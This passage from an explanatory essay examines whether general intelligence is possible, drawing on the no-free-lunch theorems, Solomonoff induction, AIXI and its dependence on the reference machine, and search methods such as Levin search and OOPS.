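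Hibbard pointed out that the physical universe probably meets his condition, because under the second law of thermodynamics it never repeats exactly. People still learn, since new situations resemble old ones and similar situations tend to have similar outcomes. He concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that the past helps predict the future, and he suggested using short programs written in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables. Proposition 2 does not apply to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because that measure gives simple environments more weight. However, Hibbard also proved that with a specially built reference machine, one environment can determine almost the whole score.

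### The argument against AGI

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* disputed the prediction that a machine could improve its own intelligence faster and faster. Chollet used the search theorem's central idea, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, to argue that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

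In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, use a similar argument to pose a dilemma for anyone who defines AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, a definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because the no-free-lunch theorem means that no single method works best for every problem. A definition limited to what people can do is feasible, but they think it is inconsistent to call it general. They put Legg and Hutter's definition in the first group and Chollet's later one, based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, in the second.

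The first half of the dilemma is a stricter standard for a general solver than most definitions set. A system can be good at a wide range of problems without being the best at each. Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't use the theorem's equal weights. No machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, but one could score far below the maximum and still score higher than a person or a chimpanzee.

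Goldfeder and colleagues also make the argument in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument differs from the theorem, and it holds only if the system must learn each task separately. A child who learns how to carry digits can add new pairs of numbers without a lesson for each sum. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for a model's capacity. The strength of the energy argument therefore depends on how much structure the tasks share, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not determine.

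They have a stronger case for specialisation when the goal is the best possible performance at one task. Google DeepMind designed AlphaFold specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and it did very well. A machine that also had to fold laundry might be worse at it. This is a reason to expect a general system to perform less well on some tasks, but not a reason to think such a system is impossible. They argue separately that competition favours specialists. They propose instead a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Such a system would be extremely broad by ordinary standards, and close to what many other researchers mean by AGI.

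### One ordered universe

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*, published the same year, argues that the theorem averages over worlds that are almost all disordered, whereas every problem that people or machines will meet comes from one highly ordered universe. Yudkowsky also thought that "the problem of being human" had turned out to be far more general than the problem of being an octopus, since it included getting to the Moon. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has likewise argued that an AGI needs to work only in the universe that exists.

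This answers the claim that the theorem makes AGI impossible, but it doesn't explain how a solver could use the universe's order. Wolpert and Macready had already warned that structure doesn't help a search method that doesn't reflect it. They agreed that real problems have unequal weights. They thought years of research on the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, had produced good methods because researchers had fitted them to the tours that interested them.

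They supported the warning by showing that all methods again perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems. Knowing only that the weights are unequal is therefore no reason to prefer any method.

But even a vague description of the structure can be enough. In the three-point case, suppose a searcher knows that the values move in at most one direction, but not which one. Six of the eight functions qualify, all except 010 and 101. If these six are equally likely, the first evaluation averages 1/2 at any point. With two evaluations, however, a searcher that checks both ends finds a 1 in five of the six cases, while one that checks the first two points finds a 1 in four. Yudkowsky's reply needs roughly this sort of assumption, that the universe is ordered in a way that a single method can exploit in many different fields.

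### General and universal

The dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that LeCun said this on a podcast and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are "extremely general" in the same sense as a Turing machine, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

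LeCun and his co-authors replied that brains don't have unlimited time and memory. They wrote that a brain can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions, and that people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They are right about the fraction, as a small case shows. Consider rules that answer yes or no to black-and-white pictures on a ten-by-ten grid. There are 2^100 such pictures, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a rule may give either answer to each, so there are 2^(2^100) rules. A memory of 10^15 bits has at most 2^(10^15) possible contents, so it could distinguish at most that many rules, which is a negligible fraction of the total.

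However, nearly all the rules that such a memory leaves out are patternless lists of 10^30 answers, with no description much shorter than the list, so nobody could state one or ask for one. The fraction is tiny because every function counts equally, the same assumption that produced the tie in the theorem. It is therefore poor evidence of limits on the problems that anyone might want to solve.

LeCun and his co-authors have a better example in chess. The game has short rules and plenty of structure, yet a modern program easily beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever. People may be bad at many other orderly problems without realising it. The chess example counts against the idea that human ability marks the limit of generality, but it does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems.

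Hassabis's argument has a gap too. A system that could represent any computable rule would not necessarily find the right one from the data it gets. Besides the time, memory and data that Hassabis mentions, it needs a preference among the rules that fit the data.

### How orderly are real problems?

The versions of the theorem for learning, which Wolpert and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show what equal weights assume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Those two can turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right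 in the last. Its average accuracy over the four is one half, however clear the pattern in the first six bowls.

Equal weights here amount to assuming that you can learn nothing about other oatmeal by tasting some. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are nothing like this. They measured how far a computer could compress a dataset's labels, which are the answers a learner has to predict, such as "cat" or "dog" for each picture. If a trained neural network predicts the labels fairly well, a program can store the network and a list of corrections in less space than the labels alone would take. This worked for collections of photographs and for most of the tables of data they tried, but it almost never works for random labels.

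They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which makes the link exact. When the labels are random, a predictor can only memorise them, so its total gain over guessing is at most about as many bits as its program contains. For a 10,000-bit program and a million random yes-or-no labels, the gain is at most about a hundredth of a bit per label, and this limit approaches zero as the dataset grows.

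Order in data would be of little use to a general problem solver if each subject had its own kind of order and needed its own learner. To test whether subjects need separate learners, Goldblum and colleagues used convolutional networks, which engineers designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels in images. They took tables of non-image data, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a picture with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels were now unrelated, so the networks' main built-in assumption was wrong, but they still predicted new cases well. Goldblum and colleagues could explain almost all of this success mathematically, because the trained networks were highly compressible.

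They found a similar preference for simplicity in language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. It could have learned this preference from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 models with random settings also produced simple sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than chance would. Some of the preference therefore comes from the design of the network.

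This is good evidence that one learner can suit many subjects, but it has limits. People collect datasets when they expect a pattern, so the sample leaves out most of what nobody thought worth recording. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a pattern. A good cipher is a short program that turns a short key into millions of digits, and no known practical method can predict the next digit without the key. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which inductive biases to build in. That seems right for the theorems with equal weights, but not for a weaker result that needs no weights.

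### What a learner still has to assume

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing them on data held back from training and keeping the most accurate. Wolpert argued from his theorems that this has no more formal justification than keeping the least accurate. Anyone who objected that real-world problems don't all have equal weight would have to prove that the actual weights favoured their own method.

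Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards, because anyone who claims that all methods are equivalent on average has to justify the average. Averaging over all possible weightings doesn't avoid the problem, since it treats the weightings equally, and that choice also needs justifying. They also doubt that it means anything to assign an objective probability to every possible learning situation.

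Without the equal weights, the no-free-lunch theorems support only a weaker claim, that any learner that is a fixed rule from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. The oatmeal case contains almost all of the proof. If the learner predicts that both untasted bowls are tasty, it does badly when both are horrible, while a learner that always predicts "horrible" does well. So no fixed rule from data alone is universal, whether the world is orderly or random, and every such rule has an inductive bias.

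But many standard methods are not fixed rules of this kind. They take two inputs, the data and a "model", which here means a set of candidate hypotheses. The simplest one picks whichever candidate made the fewest errors on the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for it. With |F| candidates and n examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n)

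With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The guarantee requires the examples to come independently from the same source as the later cases, but that source can be anything. A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would approach the worst one just as reliably. So there is a good reason to prefer one method to the other without making any claim about the universe as a whole.

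The error bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so the set can be huge. In a related calculation, Goldblum and colleagues imagined choosing among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new cases. This weakens the common argument that, because of the theorems, a human expert must choose a method for each new problem, since a program could do much of the choosing.

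Under either guarantee, if every hypothesis in the set is bad, the method will only find the least bad one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies the same limit to the preference for simplicity. It argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification, including one made up of simple hypotheses. The reasons for choosing a model usually come from earlier experience, and trusting that experience raises David Hume's problem of how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that they have not solved this problem.

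The no-free-lunch theorems do imply that a solver can beat chance only if it makes an assumption that favours some possibilities over others and matches the problems it meets. But they don't limit how simple this assumption can be or how many subjects it can cover. "The values follow a trend" was enough in the three-point case, and "the labels have a short description", together with the assumptions in a network's design, seems to work well for both photographs and airline delays. A solver could therefore work in every field that people care about and still do no better than chance on average over all possible functions.

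In a world as random as the equal weights imply, a solver that expects order does no worse than any other, because the theorems show that all methods perform equally well there. The risk is that the world has a different kind of order from the one the solver expects. In the three-point case, starting at the right does no harm when all eight functions are equally likely. It does badly only if the values tend to fall from left to right, in which case the first evaluation averages 1/4.

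## Is a prior over all computable worlds free of assumptions?

The weakest assumption that theorists have worked out in detail is that the world follows some program, which could be any program. If any starting point can be called free of assumptions, it is probably this one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to make predictions from it, and Marcus Hutter later built AIXI around his method.

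### Betting on every program

Take a reference machine that reads binary digits one at a time and writes others as it goes, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses. Under the **Solomonoff prior**, the probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of program p in binary digits. The sum leaves out any program formed by adding digits to a shorter program that already produces x. Coin tosses produce a given 20-digit program with probability 2^-20, so sequences with short programs get most of the weight. If x is the sequence so far, a learner finds the probability that the next digit is 0 by dividing M(x0) by M(x), where x0 is x followed by a 0.

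The hypotheses include random worlds. One short program copies its input, a series of coin tosses, to its output, so it represents a fair coin. Others use the tosses to simulate a biased coin, or weather that depends on the previous day's weather.

The prior's main strength is that it "dominates" every computable rival, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, derives this in a few lines. Any computable prior V corresponds to some machine fed with coin tosses. The reference machine is universal, so there is a translator, a string of digits t after which it behaves exactly like that other machine. The tosses begin with t with probability 2^(−|t|), and therefore

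M(x) ≥ 2^(−|t|) × V(x), for every sequence x

The factor depends on V but not on x, so it stays the same however long the sequence gets.

This inequality bounds total error. Suppose a predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that occurred, so that a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit and a probability of 1 means no loss. The total loss on a sequence is then −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence, so the inequality implies that the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is never more than |t| bits above V's. For example, on an endless alternating sequence, the learner that gave alternation a weight of 2^-20 loses about one bit on each of the first twenty digits and almost nothing afterwards, about 20 bits in all, whereas the learner that gave every sequence equal weight loses one bit per digit forever.

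When a fixed program generates the digits, the number of wrong predictions Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, as Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. When the digits come from a random process with computable probabilities, its predictions almost certainly converge to those probabilities. These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which weight all sequences equally, because almost no sequences can be generated by a program. Even when the digits are pure coin tosses, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is only a fixed number of bits greater than that of a predictor designed for coin tosses.

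### From prediction to action

AIXI is an agent that applies the same idea when its actions affect what it sees. It starts by giving each computable environment μ a weight, such as the 2^(−K(μ)) used in universal intelligence. A plan specifies what to do after each possible series of observations and rewards. For every possible plan, AIXI calculates the expected total reward in each environment and averages these totals using the weights. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average and receives an observation and a reward. Then it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans again.

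For example, suppose the two-button game has only three possible environments, "steady", "alternating" and "pairs", with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. All three reward the left button in the first round, so the agent presses it and learns nothing. In the second round, steady and pairs both reward left, so the agent presses left again and is correct with probability 3/4. If it loses, only alternating is left, and it makes no more mistakes. If it wins, steady has a weight of 2/3 and pairs 1/3, so it presses left a third time, and the result reveals which of the two environments it is in. The agent scores 1.0 in steady and 0.9 in each of the others, for a weighted total of 0.95, compared with 0.675 for the Stayer.

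AIXI does this with all computable environments at once. It is guaranteed to have the highest possible universal intelligence only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

### The assumption that the world is computable

Solomonoff's method learns only patterns that some program could generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, counts this restriction as a real assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

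A better defence is that people can use only computable methods, whatever nature is like. The bound on total error holds for every sequence, including those that no program generates, so Solomonoff's predictor will do almost as well on any sequence as any method people could have used. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly defended induction by arguing that it succeeds wherever success is possible.

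Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, so people cannot use it. No computable predictor could take its place, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 at each step and then writing down a digit to which the predictor gave at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor's log loss is at least one bit on every digit, and it never learns to predict the sequence.

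The mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by widening the class of hypotheses to include processes whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. This class does contain a member that dominates all the others. But Sterkenburg points out that a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can go up and down. Anyone using the method would have to decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the result is again a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

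In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) showed that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even with unlimited time and data. This is because the program that generates Putnam's sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor that fails on it, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

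A complexity slightly above n is also enough. Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n digits side by side and predicts using one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs stop printing, so the predictor needs a way to determine when to stop waiting for them. Legg supplies it with the number of programs that never stop printing, which takes about n digits to write down. In this construction, the designer therefore has to build in a fact about programs in general, not a fact about physics or any other subject.

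Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. If a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right every time once the zeros begin. Legg's theorem limits only predictors meant to learn every sequence up to some complexity, and the sequence that defeats a given predictor may never occur in practice. But the theorem means that any program we could run must fail to learn to predict some computable worlds, including some simple ones.

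### How much can the machine matter?

The other assumption is the choice of reference machine. The **invariance theorem** limits its effect. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every x

The reason is again that a program for V also runs on U with a translator in front of it. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). But he expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

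The theorem itself puts no limit on c. The physicist Markus Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. In his example, s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for s, and gives it a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. A second, "bad" computer prints s if its program is "0". If the program is "1" followed by y, it runs y on the ordinary computer. The bad computer is still universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

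Hibbard used a similar trick in his Proposition 1 to build the machine on which one environment determines almost the whole universal intelligence score. The builder can choose any environment, and a number n sets how little the others count. With n = 10, the machine works like this:

| Program | What it computes | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chosen environment | 1/2 |
| Between one and ten 0s, then a 1 | Nothing, because the machine never halts | None |
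| Eleven 0s, then any program for an ordinary machine | Whatever the ordinary machine would compute | At most 1/2048 |

An agent that performs perfectly in the chosen environment and gets no reward elsewhere scores 0.5, while one that gets no reward in the chosen environment and performs perfectly everywhere else scores less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue easily outranks the crude learner that Legg and Hutter had placed above it.

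Nobody would choose this machine in good faith, and Hibbard built it to show that the definition needs a further restriction. He also noted that, on any machine, a finite set of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. The choice of machine determines which environments are in that set.

### An agent that never tests its beliefs

Leike and Hutter then showed that a bad machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. This result carries extra weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

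Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" starts with any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero forever, which they call "hell". They give this environment most of the weight, say 100 times as much as the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the result is still a legitimate universal prior.

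Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. If AIXI disobeys, it expects hell with a probability of about 0.99, so disobedience is worth at most about 0.0099. AIXI will obey as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. While it obeys, the two hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 for its whole lifetime.

Another construction, the "indifference prior", works on an agent with a fixed lifetime. In a ten-round button game, it amounts to a machine whose programs all begin with ten random digits. Each digit determines whether the machine secretly swaps the buttons in one of the rounds. Every series of presses then has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable, resource-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

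These priors undermine universal intelligence as an objective measure. If the measure uses one machine and AIXI uses a suitably dogmatic one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. AIXI can also score badly without any change to its own machine. Its first action on that machine is fixed, so an environment can give no further reward to any agent that takes that action and permanent reward to every other agent. A measure that gives this environment nearly all the weight puts AIXI close to 0 and many other agents close to 1. If the measure uses yet another machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible.

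One property of AIXI, Pareto optimality, seemed not to depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on any machine, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too. For example, the Stayer and the Switcher both press left in the first round, and if they win, the Stayer presses left again while the Switcher presses right. In one computable environment, they win the first round, and then any agent that presses left in round two gets full reward forever, while any other agent gets nothing. Another environment rewards pressing right in the same way. Each agent does better than the other in one of these environments, so neither does at least as well in both. The same construction works for any two policies that ever act differently. Policies can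 therefore be compared without weights only over a narrower set of environments.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Legg and Hutter had conceded that this choice could affect how agents rank, but Leike and Hutter's results show that it can reverse the ranking.

### Why predictions recover and actions may not

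Defenders of Solomonoff's approach often reply that the constants stop mattering once there is enough data. They are right about prediction, and Müller's bad computer shows how quickly this can happen. It can run any ordinary program with one extra digit added, so it gives every sequence at least half the probability that the ordinary computer gives. Its user starts out with a probability above one half that the million digits of s are coming. The first digit that differs from s refutes this belief, and the mistake adds at most one bit to the total log loss.

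Recovery can also be very slow. If every useful program on some machine needs a million-digit translator, the bound allows a loss of about a million bits, and the sequence may end before the predictor has learned anything. Sterkenburg points out that although the difference per digit between any two fixed machines shrinks to nothing as the sequence gets longer, someone who fixes the sequence first can choose two machines that differ on it by any amount.

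For an agent that acts, the problem can be permanent even if the translator is short. In the dogmatic prior with odds of 100 to 1, the translator back to the ordinary machine needs only seven digits, but no amount of data removes the false belief. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so every hypothesis that makes a definite prediction is tested in every round, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently.

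The difference appears even when the agent's only task is to predict binary digits. Leike and Hutter imagine a policy that gets every third digit right and so earns a third of the possible reward, less than guessing by coin toss would earn. A dogmatic AIXI that counts future rewards will stick to this policy, because under its prior any other guess probably leads to hell. If it counts only the next reward, it predicts well, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

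The three-environment button game had no such problem because a wrong press revealed what reward the other button would have given, and no press did lasting harm. An agent can escape a bad prior by exploring, which means trying actions that don't look best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp. Whichever machine is used, its average performance approaches the best available from its current position. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to lose it a great deal of reward, and it can meet this standard even after falling into a trap, where the best available reward is low. So exploration removes the dependence on the machine only by exposing the agent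 to dangers that its prior might have correctly predicted.

### Is there a natural machine?

The computers in these examples are contrived, so the obvious remedy is to use a simple or natural one. Müller tried to define "natural" mathematically, using the idea that contrived computers are hard to imitate. The bad computer starts imitating the ordinary one as soon as it reads a "1", but the ordinary one needs the million digits of s to imitate the bad one. He imagined a random walk in which each universal computer reads random digits and turns into whichever computer those digits make it imitate. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the computer was.

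The walk does not settle into a stable distribution. Müller constructed an endless chain of computers, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue along the chain forever without returning. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stable distribution, which removes part of the dependence on the machine. But each such set has equally good alternatives that differ only by a systematic renaming of the outputs.

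Müller gave this a physical interpretation. To describe the gas in a box, you can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the order affects the length of the description. He thought that every attempt to eliminate machine dependence would run into this ambiguity. That seems right if the aim is to find a single correct machine. But the ambiguity doesn't show that the bad computer is as reasonable as the ordinary one, or that sensible choices differ by much.

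Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" may be a fair guess about sensible choices, but whether that is a small difference depends on the use. A difference of 300 bits hardly affects the complexity of a long novel, but in a prior it can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90. A predictor with plenty of data can overcome this difference, since 300 bits is less than forty characters of ordinary computer text, but an agent choosing its first few actions doesn't yet have the data to do so. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predictors trained on data from one machine and tested under the prior of another. The guarantee on their average performance keeps its form, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translator. A difference of ten bits in complexity can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up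 to about a million.

An appeal to simplicity can't settle the choice, and Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. The error bound follows from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis gets some weight. The same family of priors can also be described without mentioning short programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's use of a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a reason for their weights.

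Recent work has mostly tried to manage the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), for example, proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out. Researchers could still write programs in their favourite languages, but they would have to count the interpreters as part of their prior knowledge. This would make priors comparable and expose hidden ones. However, the agreed machine would be a convention, like the prime meridian, and agreeing on it would give no reason to expect the world to be simple on that machine.

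*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead accepts only predictions that are the same on every universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s grows longer, the probability of another 1 approaches certainty. The restriction is principled, but it leaves out how likely another 1 is after any particular number of 1s, which a solver with limited data needs to know.

Another way to avoid choosing a single machine is to spread weight over all of them. Young did this and proved that the result is also a Solomonoff prior, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights over machines. This form is still useful because it describes how a system could learn its prior. As the system sees more datasets from the same source, it shifts weight towards machines on which such data are simple, and its average excess error falls to zero. How much data it needs depends on its initial weights.

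Real systems can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate it is almost empty. For any computable method, someone can define a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation. To justify calling one approximation better than another, a designer must argue for a particular machine, which Sterkenburg thinks would amount to arguing for a particular inductive bias.

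Hibbard's remedy is to write environments in an ordinary programming language. This supports this view, because the language's built-in arithmetic would give more weight to worlds that resemble the physical one. People find such a language natural partly because they designed it to describe the world they live in, so a designer who chooses it because it seems natural is relying on knowledge of that world.

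## What does starting with little knowledge cost in computing time and in irreversible mistakes?

A badly chosen reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, however long the sequence gets. But that predictor has unlimited computing time, and a wrong prediction never destroys it. A real solver has neither advantage, and if it starts with little knowledge, it has to search for methods that a better-informed solver would already have and try actions without knowing which ones are dangerous.

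### Running every program at once

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer, 89 and 97, with one multiplication. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method for problems like this, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. **Levin search** runs every possible program side by side and checks each one's output. A program L bits long gets a share of 2^(−L) of the computing time, so every extra bit halves its share. Programs that never stop don't keep the others from running, because they can't exceed their share.

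If a three-bit program would find and check the factors in 100 steps, it gets one step in eight, so the search ends by about step 800. More generally, for any program p that solves the problem,

time of Levin search ≤ 2^L × time of p

where L is the length of p in bits and the time of p includes checking its answer. The user doesn't need to know which program is best, or whether anybody has ever written it. Levin later recalled that he had been excited by the way Kolmogorov and Solomonoff used a universal machine to define complexity. He noticed that a similar construction gives an algorithm for search problems that is optimal up to a constant factor.

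This guarantee doesn't violate the no-free-lunch theorems, although *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes it as seeming too good to be true and likely to violate one of them. Those theorems weight every function equally, and for almost all functions, no program that produces the answer is much shorter than the answer. For these functions, 2^L is about as large as the number of possible answers, so the guarantee is no better than trying them all.

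Like the Solomonoff prior, Levin search favours short programs, but its preference can't lead to a wrong answer because it checks every answer before accepting it. A poor choice of programming language only makes the search slower.

### What a bit costs

Suppose the best solver for some problem is 50 bits long and runs in a millionth of a second. The factor 2^50 is about 10^15, so Levin search could take 36 years. Now suppose the designer adds a library of 32 useful routines to the language. Five bits are enough to name one of them, so a solver that needs three routines is 15 bits long. The factor falls to about 33,000, and the search takes a thirtieth of a second.

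The library is domain knowledge, since somebody had to know which routines would be useful. A designer who isn't sure can split the computing time equally between programs that use the library and programs in the original language. If the library is useless, the search takes 71 years instead of 36, but if it is useful, the search still takes only a fifteenth of a second. So when answers are easy to check and a wrong guess wastes only time, guessing at useful knowledge is well worthwhile. It is less worthwhile if the designer has a thousand rival libraries to try, because dividing the time among them slows the search as much as ten extra bits of program length would.

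Faster computers don't help much, because a machine that is a thousand times faster can find programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation. He estimated that in one minute it might find a new 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run. Finding a 300-bit program that runs for the same number of steps would take about 10^30 minutes.

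### Only five times slower

Levin search multiplies the best program's running time by 2^L on every input, however large the input is. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this factor with 5. His algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that always gives the right answer, and it divides its time among three jobs:

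- A tenth of the time goes to listing every possible formal proof, looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the specification within a stated time limit.
- Another tenth goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever of these programs currently has the lowest limit.

For any program that has such a proof, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

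5 × t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c

steps, where t is the program's proven time limit, and d and c depend on the program but not on the input. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ steps. Nobody knew whether a program could do it in a number of steps proportional to n² log n. If a provably correct one exists, Hutter's algorithm already comes within about a factor of 5 of it on large enough tables.

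But the tables would have to be unimaginably large, because c includes the time needed to find the proof, which doubles with every bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c exceeds 10^300. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite", and he thinks one may regard both algorithms as academic exercises. Hutter's remarkable theoretical result turned the extra computing time caused by ignorance from a multiplier into an added constant, but the constant is too large for practical use.

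The algorithm also requires a well-defined problem. Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all." That requirement excludes much of what people want a general problem solver to do, such as running a shop well, where nobody can write down exactly what counts as a correct answer.

### Reusing old solutions

Neither algorithm gets faster with practice. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) does, because it stores each program that works. On the next problem, it spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on fresh programs, which can call or copy any stored program. If the old solutions are useless, the search takes about twice as long as it would without them.

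Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate the moves for any number of discs. In a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three discs.

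Schmidhuber then had OOPS start with an easier problem, writing a row of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general program for this in about a third of a day, and within another three days it found one that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of discs. The Hanoi program's first three instructions make the building blocks of the earlier solution more probable in the rest of the search. By Schmidhuber's calculation, solving the easier problem first raised the probability of generating a Hanoi solution by a factor of about 2,000, from 4.5 × 10^-14 to 9.3 × 10^-11. This is equivalent to making the program eleven bits shorter, and it cut the search from several years to a few days.

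OOPS had considerable built-in knowledge even before the lesson. Schmidhuber had given it instructions for moving a disc and for swapping the roles of the pegs, supplied the number of discs, and made the relevant instructions easier to find. He also chose the lesson, and he warns that a badly chosen one can take more time than it saves. If he had removed every instruction except the seven that the solution needs, OOPS could have solved the ten-disc puzzle in less than an hour without any lesson. He calls search time "a natural measure of initial bias", and on this puzzle it ranges from under an hour to several years, depending on what he supplied.

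After each failed program, OOPS must put everything back as it was. Schmidhuber notes that this works for a simulated robot arm but that nobody can guarantee it for a real one. *Goedel Machines*, a paper on programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that doing so will be beneficial, concludes that neither Levin search nor OOPS applies directly to agents that act for reward, because such agents can't test every behaviour.

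### The red button

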